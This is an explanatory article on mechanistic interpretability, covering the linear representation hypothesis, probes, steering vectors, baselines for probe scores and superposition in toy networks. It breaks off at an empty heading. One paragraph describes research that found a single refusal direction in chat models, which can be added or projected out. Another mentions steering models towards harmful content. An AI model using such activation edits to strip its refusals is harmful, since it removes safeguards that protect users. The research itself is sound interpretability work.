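# Concepts as directions in the latent space of neural networks

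## Activations, directions and the claim about concepts

A neural network turns an input into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic. When a language model processes the phrase "the queen", the intermediate results are lists of numbers, often thousands of entries long, and individual entries may not mean anything to a person. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes, relies heavily on one proposal for reading these lists. Under this proposal, each list is a point in a space of many dimensions, and a concept such as royalty is a direction in that space. The further a point lies along that direction, the more strongly the network is taken to represent the input as royal.

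### From text to activation vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by the network's weights, adds the results, and passes new numbers on. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the prediction error, and they stay fixed after training ends. Activations are the numbers that the layers compute from a particular input, so they change with every sentence.

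An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input, or for one token of it. These vectors are points in the latent space, which has one dimension for each number in the list. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this space with the visible space of tokens. Tokens are readable and finite in number, whereas latent vectors vary continuously and their individual coordinates seldom match anything a person would recognise.

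Most large language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps a running activation vector for each token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as a plain sum. The model looks up a starting vector for the token, its embedding, and every layer adds its own output:

residual stream = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

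Attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. In a passage about San Francisco, the embedding of "bridge" carries only the word's general meaning. An attention head, one of several parallel units in the layer, computes a query vector from "bridge" and a key vector from each earlier token. Where the query and key match well, the head copies content from the earlier token's stream into the stream for "bridge". MLP layers work on one token's stream at a time. An MLP layer expands the vector into a longer one, suppresses entries below a threshold, compresses the result to the original length and adds it back to the stream. This lets it combine "Golden Gate" with "bridge" and add associated facts stored in its weights, such as the city where the bridge stands.

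After the last layer, the model scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector with a vector stored for that token. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

Because layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer contributes stays there until a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can use different parts of it without interfering with each other. *Talking Heads*, a paper on how layers pass information along, found that in two language models, early layers put features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them from there. One such subspace in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has only three dimensions.

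### Reading a concept off a vector

A direction in latent space is represented by a vector of length one. The projection of an activation vector onto a direction measures how far the activation vector extends in that direction. It is calculated with the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results.

Three dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic, with invented numbers. Let the royalty direction be (1, 0, 0) and the roundness direction (0, 1, 0), and suppose that "the queen" produces the activation vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). Then:

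- royalty: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.9
- roundness: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.1

So the network represents the queen as very royal and hardly round. The remaining 0.4 lies along a third direction, which could stand for femininity or some unnamed concept.

Real concepts rarely lie exactly on one axis as they do in this example, where a single number gives each concept's value. If we rotate the whole space so that royalty points along (0.6, 0, 0.8), "the queen" moves to (0.22, 0.1, 0.96). No entry now equals her royalty, but the projection still recovers it: 0.22 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.9. If all the network's weights were rotated to match, it would produce the same text as before. As Elhage and colleagues point out, this holds in general for the residual stream, so there is no reason to expect its axes to mean anything.

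A neuron is one entry in the list, so it is only one of the possible directions, the one along its own axis. Inside an MLP layer the axes are special because the threshold acts on each entry separately, and a feature may line up with a neuron there. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons in large language models seldom correspond to one clean feature, and that many respond to several unrelated things.

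A cluster, unlike a direction, is a region where similar inputs land close together. Different cats form a cluster because they have similar scores for furriness, pointed ears and many other features. A direction gives every input a coordinate, whether or not the input is in the cluster. Suppose "a round throne" is at (0.7, 0.8, 0.2) and "a round table" is at (0.1, 0.8, 0.2) in the original, unrotated space. The throne is 0.6 from the table and about 0.75 from the queen, so sorting by distance would group it with the furniture. But on the royalty direction it scores 0.7, much closer to the queen's 0.9 than to the table's 0.1.

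### The linear representation hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input that the network has learned to represent, whether or not people have a word for it. The term is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues settled on properties that a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron for, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular. They had considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Limiting the term to properties that people understand would exclude, for example, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model found before any chemist did.

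The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in latent space. When several features are present at once, the activation vector is their weighted sum. For the queen:

(0.9, 0.1, 0.4) = 0.9 × royalty + 0.1 × roundness + 0.4 × the third feature

The word "linear" describes only this last step, from features to activation vector. Working out from raw text that a passage is about a queen may take any amount of non-linear computation.

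The 2022 paper's main argument for why a network would store concepts as directions is that this makes them easy for the next layer to use. A layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, and a weighted sum is a projection, up to scale. If royalty lies along a direction, the next layer can extract it in one step, whereas extracting it from a tangled curve might take several layers. This makes linear storage likely where it is possible, but it is far from a proof that every feature is stored linearly.

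The original wording also conflated two ideas, as Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, later acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that each feature occupies a single dimension. The second is that features add together, and that a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Olah considers the second idea deeper, and most methods that researchers use on directions depend on it.

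In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They complain that many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it. In their view, a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only once the researcher names the model, layer, feature and dataset, and says whether all features are supposed to be linear or only some.

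One of their examples shows that the result can depend heavily on the choice of feature. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of games of Othello, a board game with black and white discs, and then fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. Probes for whether a disc was black or white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. Probes for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99 per cent of the time. The network did represent the board linearly, but in terms that people would not have tried first.

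### Why predicting text would produce features

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) build on the hypothesis to argue that a model reaches a first tier of understanding, conceptual understanding, when it forms a feature that connects the different ways one entity or property can appear. For example, the phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark", a Japanese sentence about an orange bridge and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge in fog can all move the activation vector along the same direction. In their account, the second tier is a grasp of how features combine into facts about the world, and the third is the discovery of a principle that unifies many facts. Whether "understanding" is the right word is disputed. A more immediate question is why a system that only predicts tokens would form such features.

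They answer that a model learns to distinguish inputs only where this helps it tell good continuations from bad ones. Text about the Golden Gate Bridge and text about the Brooklyn Bridge continue differently, with different cities, dates and engineers. A model that confused the two would make avoidable errors, so training would adjust its weights until the two kinds of text produced different activations. Different descriptions of the same bridge call for similar continuations, so one representation can serve them all. On this account, the model would never learn a distinction that didn't affect what came next, because learning it wouldn't reduce error.

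In the final layer, a next token's score is the dot product of the activation vector with that token's stored vector. Suppose two contexts lead to identical probabilities for every next token. Then the difference between their activation vectors must have the same dot product with every stored token vector, because the probabilities depend on the differences between scores. The two activation vectors can therefore differ only in directions that don't affect the prediction. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) derive a related result from a simplified model of training. They find that as training goes on, the vectors for contexts followed by the same set of next tokens converge to the same point when projected onto a suitable subspace.

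There is a matching result for words. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, measures how differently two tokens are used by the Hellinger distance H between the distributions of contexts in which they occur, which is zero when the distributions are the same. Let D be the squared distance between the two tokens' embeddings, ε the model's prediction error and p the frequency of the rarer token. Under certain regularity conditions,

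√(1 − e^(−cD)) − √(ε/p) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − e^(−CD)) + √(ε/p),

where c and C are positive constants of the model. If prediction were perfect, the error terms would vanish, and two tokens with the same contexts would have to share one embedding. For rare tokens p is small, the error terms are large, and the guarantee weakens. In a simulation with 16 invented groups of words, the distances between the groups' embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts, although the model had never received the groupings.

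This explains why "duke" and "earl" should end up close together, but it explains less about directions. Nearness relates two points, while the linear hypothesis requires the step from "man" to "king" to resemble the step from "woman" to "queen".

Shared continuations cannot be the full explanation. Most long stretches of text occur only once in the training data, with a single next token, so two contexts rarely share a continuation. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, built toy languages to study this case. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs contained an arbitrary identifier, a shade such as dark red and a shape variant such as a small circle. The correct output was one of eight labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. As given to the model, the label for a red circle was no more similar to the label for a red square than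 to the label for a blue star.

Early in training, the transformers nonetheless grouped inputs by shared colour and shape. With more training this grouping faded, most clearly in the larger models, and the eight classes moved towards being equally far apart in the last layer. Some of the grouping could remain visible in earlier layers.

The experiment gives some reason to doubt Beckmann and Queloz's account. The transformers unsurprisingly learned colour and shape, since a model needed both to choose the right label. But nothing in the labels favoured placing red circles near red squares. That arrangement came from the way training proceeds, and further training gradually removed it. The need to predict well seems to explain which distinctions a network draws better than it explains why the network represents them along shared directions. It is unclear how much the late stage matters for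 full-sized language models, because reaching it took thousands of passes over a tiny dataset.

### Royalty, truthfulness and roundness as tests

The case for directions therefore has to rest on particular concepts, and networks need different things to represent different concepts. Royalty is an attribute of a word that "queen" has and "woman" lacks in nearly any sentence, so even a model that gives each word one fixed vector could have a royalty direction. Researchers can look for it by comparing words that differ in little else.

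Truthfulness is a property of whole statements. Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" in "Canberra is the capital of Australia" makes the statement false, though neither word is true or false by itself. A network could represent this difference in truth only after its layers had combined the tokens and drawn on stored facts. Anyone who claims to have found a truth direction must also rule out the possibility that it represents something else, such as how familiar a sentence is.

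Roundness is a perceptual property that comes in degrees, so an orange is rounder than an egg. For gradable properties like this one, Beckmann and Queloz expect the size of the projection to reflect how much a thing has the property. For an entity, or a property that a thing either has or lacks, they take the size to reflect how strongly the input evokes it. These two readings can conflict for roundness. A long paragraph about why a brick is not round strongly evokes roundness, but the projection should still be small if it measures how round the brick is.

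## How a concept's direction is found and tested

Researchers usually find a concept's direction from labelled examples. They collect inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it, record an activation vector for each, and fit a direction along which the two groups differ. They then check the direction on inputs that weren't used in the fitting. After that, they can intervene, which means changing the activations along the direction while the model runs and observing the effect on the output.

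### From labelled examples to a direction

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied this procedure to 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 Meta model. One is short-sightedness, the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. Each example is a multiple-choice question, such as whether to take 10 dollars today or 100 dollars in a week. Braun made two copies of each question, one ending with the letter of the short-sighted answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer. The copies are otherwise identical, so the difference between their activations cannot come from the question's topic or wording.

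If the short-sighted answer to every question were B, the resulting direction might only separate B from A. A researcher therefore has to make A the short-sighted answer in about half of the questions, so that the effect of the letter averages out.

The researcher also has to choose a layer and a token position. A token's activations can't reflect words that come after it, and early layers may not yet have computed the concept. Braun recorded the 4,096-entry residual stream vector at the answer letter after layer 13 of 32. In earlier experiments on the same model, steering had been most effective in the middle layers.

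The simplest way to fit a direction is the difference in means. Let μ₊ be the average activation vector for examples with the concept and μ₋ the average for examples without it. Then:

s = μ₊ − μ₋

Dividing s by its length gives the direction. Braun used 250 pairs of examples for each behaviour, which seems to be plenty, because for most behaviours a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

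A logistic probe is a linear probe that converts its weighted sum into a probability:

P(concept given a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + b)))

Here a is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that make the correct labels of the training examples most probable. The direction is w, scaled to length one. The difference in means depends only on two averages, while the logistic probe also depends on how individual examples scatter around them.

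Linear discriminant analysis uses the scatter explicitly:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The matrix Σ records how much each entry varies among examples of the same class and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot.

To test any of these directions, the researcher projects the activation vectors of new examples onto it, which gives one number per example. A common summary is the AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Braun mainly used the discriminability index, which divides the gap between the two groups' average scores, m₊ and m₋, by their typical spread:

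d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((v₊ + v₋)/2)

where v₊ and v₋ are the variances of the scores within each group.

### Reading directions and writing directions

The three formulas often give different directions, and which one is best depends on what the direction will be used for. Suppose activation vectors have two entries, and average (0, 0) for examples without the concept and (1, 1) for examples with it. Within each group, the entries vary independently, with a variance of 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The difference in means is (1, 1). Linear discriminant analysis divides each entry of that difference by its variance, which gives (1, 0.25). The concept shifts both entries equally, but the second is noisier, so a good classifier gives it less weight.

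The direction (1, 0.25) is better than (1, 1) for reading the concept off an activation vector, with a d′ of 1.12 against 0.89. If the noise follows a bell curve, the AUROCs are about 0.79 and 0.74.

The direction (1, 1) is better for writing the concept into an activation vector, because adding it to a typical example without the concept gives a typical example with the concept. Moving the same starting example along (1, 0.25) until the discriminant scores it as a typical case of the concept shifts it by about (1.18, 0.29). A later layer that used only the second entry would then receive less than a third of the usual shift.

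Reading directions also have to cancel interference from other features. Suppose an activation vector has two entries. Royalty adds only to the first, along (1, 0), while formal style adds equally to both, along (1, 1). The amount of royalty is then the first entry minus the second, so the reading direction is (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the activation vector adds two units of royalty and removes one unit of formal style. A researcher who steered along this direction should expect text that is more royal and more casual.

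Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for image models in 2018. To find one for stripes, a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, records a layer's activations for each, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weight vector is the concept activation vector. Researchers mainly used it to test whether a prediction is sensitive to the concept, by checking whether shifting the activations slightly along the vector raises the score of a class such as "zebra".

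That test uses a decoding direction, which extracts a concept, for a task that calls for an encoding direction, which inserts one. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) note in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* that researchers have often used decoding directions where encoding directions would fit better. For this reason, a later variant of the concept activation vector, the pattern concept activation vector, uses the difference between the two groups' means.

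Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that steering vectors and probes are different mathematical objects. A steering vector is a displacement from one point in latent space to another, while a probe is a rule that assigns a number to every point. They are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length.

The step between the group averages and the discriminant change differently when the coordinates are rescaled. Suppose someone doubles the second entry of every activation vector in the two-entry example, which changes the units but not the information in the data. The step becomes (1, 2). The discriminant's second weight must be halved to give every example the same score as before, so the discriminant becomes (1, 0.125). The dot product of the two vectors is 1.25 in both sets of units, but their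 cosine similarity falls from 0.86 to 0.55. Researchers often use cosine similarity to compare probes with steering vectors, and in this example its value depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

Yao and colleagues prove that no general rule can turn probes into steering vectors consistently under every invertible change of coordinates. A rule becomes possible once the researcher fixes how to measure lengths and angles, but it is consistent only under changes that preserve those lengths and angles, such as rotations. The "group action" in the paper's title specifies which changes of coordinates a researcher treats as irrelevant and what each change does to the object under study.

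An attention head uses its query and key vectors only through their dot products. In a standard head, doubling one entry of every query and halving the same entry of every key therefore leaves the output unchanged. This rescaling does change the angles between the keys, so those angles can't be part of what the model computes. This particular rescaling isn't possible in the residual stream, so comparisons of angles are more reliable there.

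Evidence that a vector is an accurate probe is not automatically evidence that steering along it will work, or vice versa. Lee and colleagues treat probing and steering as separate versions of the linear representation hypothesis, one about measuring a concept and the other about changing it. Yao and colleagues object to conclusions that combine the two kinds of evidence without stating the geometry that connects them. They do not claim that published probes or steering vectors fail at their own tasks.

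### Why a high probe score can mislead

If each vector has 4,096 entries, a linear probe can fit any labelling of 4,096 training examples, provided that no example's vector is a weighted sum of the others. High accuracy on the training examples is therefore very weak evidence that the probe has found the concept. Testing on new sentences helps, but they mostly reuse words from the training sentences, so a probe can still score well by memorising a label for each word.

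Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect when a probe memorises the label for each word. The researcher gives every word a random label, keeps it the same across sentences, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the language model can't have learned them, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. If a probe scored 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels, the 97 per cent would be weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

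A probe can also succeed because the wording of the input gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the score that a classifier can reach from simple properties of the input, such as which short strings of letters occur in it. The ceiling is the score that anyone could reach from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and a probe's result becomes a share of it:

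share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg first tried this on small transformers for which both reference points were known exactly. Each transformer received the results of several simulated studies and had to estimate the overall effect, which required inferring how much the true effects varied between studies. When Garg moved to data with noisier studies, the R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) of a probe for the studies' combined precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40. This drop probably does not mean that the representation broke down on unfamiliar data, because the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, as noisier studies provide less information. The share of headroom that the probe recovered rose from 78 to 82 per cent.

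For language models, Garg computed the floors from wording and set the ceiling to 1 because the true ceiling was unknown. Some well-known results held up. For the coordinates of places around the world, the spelling of place names alone gave an R² of 0.61, and probes recovered 63 to 77 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling. Within New York City, spelling gave an R² of 0.33, while probes reached 0.22 in a small model and 0.36 in a large one. Such scores could come from borough names and street numbers in the text, so they don't show that the model has a map of the city.

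Probes for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and income level were about as accurate as a classifier that counted words in the conversation. The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time, and the classifier 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations came from role-play designed to reveal these attributes. The model may well represent them, but this dataset can't show whether it does.

A floor also depends on which simple properties the researcher includes. A stronger text classifier would raise it, but one that is too strong might do the same computation the researcher hoped to find in the model.

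### The Othello probes again

Floors also change how to read the Othello experiment, in which linear probes did far worse at identifying a disc's colour than at identifying whether it belonged to the player about to move. In Othello, a move flips any opposing discs that it traps, so a disc can change colour many times after it is placed. Garg built a floor that used only which player had placed each disc and ignored later flips. It was right 80 per cent of the time. The linear probe for black, white or empty squares was right 74 per cent of the time, which might have seemed like partial success without the floor for comparison.

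When the labels were "mine", "theirs" or empty, the corresponding floor was 81 per cent. The linear probe reached 99 per cent, closing more than nine-tenths of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, so it must have detected the effect of turning discs over.

The choice of feature matters so much because a linear probe can compute only a weighted sum. A disc can be scored +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The turn can be scored +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is the product of these two numbers, with +1 for black, and no weighted sum of them equals their product. The direction that stands for "black" on one turn stands for "white" on the next, so the two cancel over a whole game. A non-linear probe can multiply, and Garg found that one recovered 45 per cent of the headroom for colours.

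### Adding a direction or projecting it out

Even a probe that outperforms every control shows only that the information is present in the activations. The model might never use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations, run the rest of the model, and see whether its output changes.

One way is steering, which adds a multiple of a vector to the activations:

a′ = a + λs

The number λ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the concept. Another is to project the direction out. If u is the direction, with length one, then:

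a′ = a − (a·u)u

This takes away the vector's projection onto u and leaves a projection of zero. In the rotated example from the previous section, royalty was (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "the queen" was (0.22, 0.1, 0.96), with a projection of 0.9. Projecting royalty out gives:

(0.22, 0.1, 0.96) − 0.9 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.1, 0.24)

The new vector's projection onto the royalty direction is −0.32 × 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.8 = 0, and its component perpendicular to that direction is unchanged.

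Steering tests whether moving along a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and projecting the direction out tests whether the model depends on it for that behaviour. In the Othello transformer, Nanda and colleagues steered along the "mine" and "theirs" directions and changed which moves the network predicted, as if the discs on the board belonged to the other player. This is much better evidence than the probe's 99 per cent accuracy alone, because it connects the direction to what the network does.

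The choice between reading and writing directions also matters for projecting out. In the two-entry example, removing the writing direction (1, 1) makes the group averages equal, but removing the reading direction (1, 0.25) leaves a difference of about (−0.18, 0.71), so a new probe could still tell the groups apart better than chance. An experimenter who projected out a probe's weights and saw no change in behaviour might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the concept.

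Arditi and colleagues ran both kinds of test in 2024 on refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. They computed one difference-in-means vector for refusal. Adding the vector and projecting it out both had the expected effects, and they concluded that a single direction mediates refusal. Yao and colleagues object that the two tests used the vector differently. The effect of adding it depended on its length and sign, but the effect of projecting it out depended only on the line through it, so a vector half as long or pointing the opposite way would have given the same result. They think the claim of one refusal direction is stronger than either test supports, though they accept that both operations are valid. The results are still some evidence for the claim, because the same vector passed both tests and could have failed either one.

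### When steering fails

Braun tested each of the 36 steering vectors on 500 new questions. For each question, he subtracted the model's score for the opposite answer from its score for the answer that matched the behaviour, and measured how much steering changed this difference. Steering changed some behaviours a lot and others hardly at all, and on some questions it made the behaviour less likely. Tan and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2024 for this model and another, Qwen. Mostly the same behaviours were hard to steer in both models, which suggests that the cause lies more in the behaviours or their datasets than in the particular model.

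Two measurements on the training activations predicted how well steering would work. The first is how similar the directions from individual examples are. Each pair of copies gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these. If two pairs give (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with either, so it represents neither pair well. The individual difference vectors mostly pointed along the steering vector for the six most steerable behaviours, but were scattered for the six least steerable, with some at right angles to the steering vector.

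The second measurement is d′ along the steering vector. Steering worked well where the examples with and without the behaviour formed two separate groups, and had little effect or backfired more often where the groups overlapped. Across the 36 behaviours, both measurements correlated significantly with the size of the effect and with the share of questions on which steering backfired. Both take little compute and can be made before steering, so they are useful for identifying behaviours on which it may work poorly.

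Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. The correlations are consistent with this, but they could also arise because some datasets group several different behaviours under one name, each with a good direction of its own. The experiments also cover only one layer of one rather old model.

Another of his results casts doubt on the idea that each behaviour has one correct direction. He built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer letter. For the same behaviour, different kinds of prompt gave clearly different directions, but the vectors steered about equally well on average. Each vector might combine a shared component with by-products of its prompt. If so, none of them is the model's own direction for the behaviour, but each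 overlaps with that direction enough to have an effect.

Choosing how much of the vector to add is also difficult. A small multiple may not overcome the model's existing tendency, while a large one makes the text incoherent. One explanation is that a large shift produces activations unlike any that occurred in training, so later layers can't respond to them usefully.

### Extracting and steering hundreds of concepts

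*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to find a direction for any concept a researcher can name. The method starts from the concept and needs as few as 64 labelled prompts. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, are auxiliary networks that break activations down into a large learned list of directions, which the researcher must then search for the right one.

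It fits a non-linear predictor, a recursive feature machine, to the activations at each layer. The predictor scores a new activation vector x by how similar it is to the training examples. Its measure of similarity between x and an example z is:

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

where L sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. The matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards the distance, and at first all directions count equally. After the first fit, the method computes the gradient of the predictor f at each of the n training examples, which is the direction in which a small step changes the prediction fastest. It then updates M to:

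M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Directions that affected the prediction now count for more in the distance between examples, and the predictor is refit using the new distances. After a few rounds, the concept vector for that layer is the leading eigenvector of M, the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive overall.

For detection, the method projects activations onto the concept vectors of every layer and trains a final classifier on the results. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it identified hallucinated answers on one benchmark with 93.8 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, prompted to judge the same answers, reached 65.2 per cent. Much of the advantage doesn't depend on the new predictor, since ordinary logistic probes reached 93.5 per cent when combined across layers and 92.8 per cent at the best single layer. The experimenters compared the method with other activation methods and with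 prompted models, but not with a classifier that used only the wording of the answers, which would have been a useful baseline.

To steer a model, the method adds a multiple of each layer's concept vector to that layer's activations. Beaglehole and colleagues used this to steer models towards other human languages, programming languages, Shakespearean English and harmful content. They could also combine concepts by adding their vectors.

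It is a little surprising that this method works for writing, because the direction it extracts is a reading direction. If the predictor were linear, its gradient would be the weight vector w everywhere, M would be wwᵀ, and the leading eigenvector would be w itself, so the method generalises a linear probe. Its success suggests that reading and writing directions are often close enough in practice, although nothing guarantees this.

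MIT News reported the work's publication in *Science* in February 2026. The tests covered 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, academic experts and people who love a particular place. According to ScienceBlog's *Peeking Inside the Secret Lives of AI Chatbots*, steering worked for roughly 80 per cent of the concepts in Llama 3.3 70B and about 63 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B.

A follow-up by two other researchers and Radhakrishnan shows how far such figures depend on the details of extraction. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and varied only the token from which they took the activations. All the candidates came from the few formatting tokens that end every prompt and introduce the assistant's reply. The share of concepts that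 they could steer changed as follows:

| Class of concept | Marker that opens the reply's header | Marker that closes the header | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Love of a place | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

The earlier work took activations from the marker that closes the header. About nine in ten fears then seemed impossible to steer, but most of them responded to steering when the activations came from a token two places earlier. Other fitting methods, including the difference in means and logistic regression, were similarly sensitive to the choice of token.

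The last column of the table gives results for choosing a token separately at each layer. Half of the training prompts began with an instruction, such as to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage. Davarmanesh and colleagues chose the token that attends most to that instruction, on the assumption that the concept is most active there. They also replaced the yes-or-no training labels with the amount of attention, and steered only at layers where attention to the instruction was reliably high. With all three changes, steering succeeded for about 95 per cent of the concepts.

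A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a direction for a concept, because the experimenter may have looked at the wrong token. Braun's low scores may have the same cause, since he took all his activations from a single position and layer. A success is also ambiguous. The contrast was between prompts that told the model to play a part and prompts that did not, so a vector for fear of marriage may reproduce the state of a model that is following this instruction. Successful steering alone doesn't show whether a novel about a reluctant bride would move the activations along the same direction.

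## How one space can hold more concepts than it has dimensions

In the three-dimensional example, royalty, roundness and the third feature each had their own axis. A fourth feature could not, because a space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. The residual stream of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, and the model's training text surely mentions more people and places than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles.

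### What an overlap costs

Suppose the roundness direction tilts towards royalty to make room for other features, moving from (0, 1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation vector for "the queen" is still (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), but its projection onto roundness is now:

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.62

The queen scored 0.1 before, and now she looks fairly round. Writing her vector as a sum of features shows where the extra roundness comes from:

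(0.9, 0.1, 0.4) = 0.825 × royalty + 0.125 × roundness + 0.4 × the third feature

Only 0.125 of the 0.62 is roundness. The other 0.495 is her royalty, 0.825, multiplied by the overlap of 0.6 between the two directions. This contribution from another concept is called interference.

A later layer can filter out some interference with a threshold. If it subtracts 0.65 from every roundness score and replaces negative results with zero, the queen's score becomes 0. An orange with a roundness of 1 and no royalty lies at (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its score drops from 1 to 0.35, which later weights can scale back up.

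The filter works badly when both features are strong. A crown with a royalty of 1 and a roundness of 1 lies at (1.6, 0.8, 0), so its roundness score is 1.6. The filter reduces this to 0.95, nearly three times the result for the equally round orange. Superposition therefore causes little error only if overlapping features seldom occur together.

### What small networks learned to store

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition, using networks small enough to inspect completely. Each input x was a list of invented features. A feature was zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into a shorter one, h, and then reconstructed it as x′:

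h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and Wᵀ reads the features by projecting h onto those same directions. The vector b adds a constant to each reading, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduced the squared reconstruction errors, weighted by the importance the experimenters had assigned to each feature.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity, or how often they were zero. When the features were never zero, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

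The ReLU makes these arrangements workable by setting negative readings to zero. If only one feature of an opposite pair is active, the other gets a negative reading, which the ReLU corrects to zero. If both are equally active, they cancel and the network can't recover either. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while the rest are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.81. An active feature therefore produces two negative readings, which the ReLU removes, and two small positive ones, which a negative constant in b can push below zero so that the ReLU removes them too.

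Without the ReLU, the networks never stored more features than they had dimensions. The loss for that case shows why:

loss ≈ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction, a vector whose length can vary. The first sum falls as the network stores more features at full length. The second sum covers pairs of different features and rises with any overlap, positive or negative. This rise always outweighs the gain from storing an extra feature. With the ReLU, negative overlaps cause no error when only one feature is active, and when sparsity is high, most inputs with any active features have only one.

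The change could also be abrupt. In networks with two features and one dimension, small changes in sparsity or importance switched the second feature from absent to superposed.

Elhage and colleagues found similar patterns with 80 features in 20 dimensions, but thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Their features occurred independently of one another, and the network's main task was only to reproduce them, whereas language models have to compute with features that often occur together. Beckmann and Queloz treat superposition as a working hypothesis that later research may overturn.

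### Counting nearly perpendicular directions

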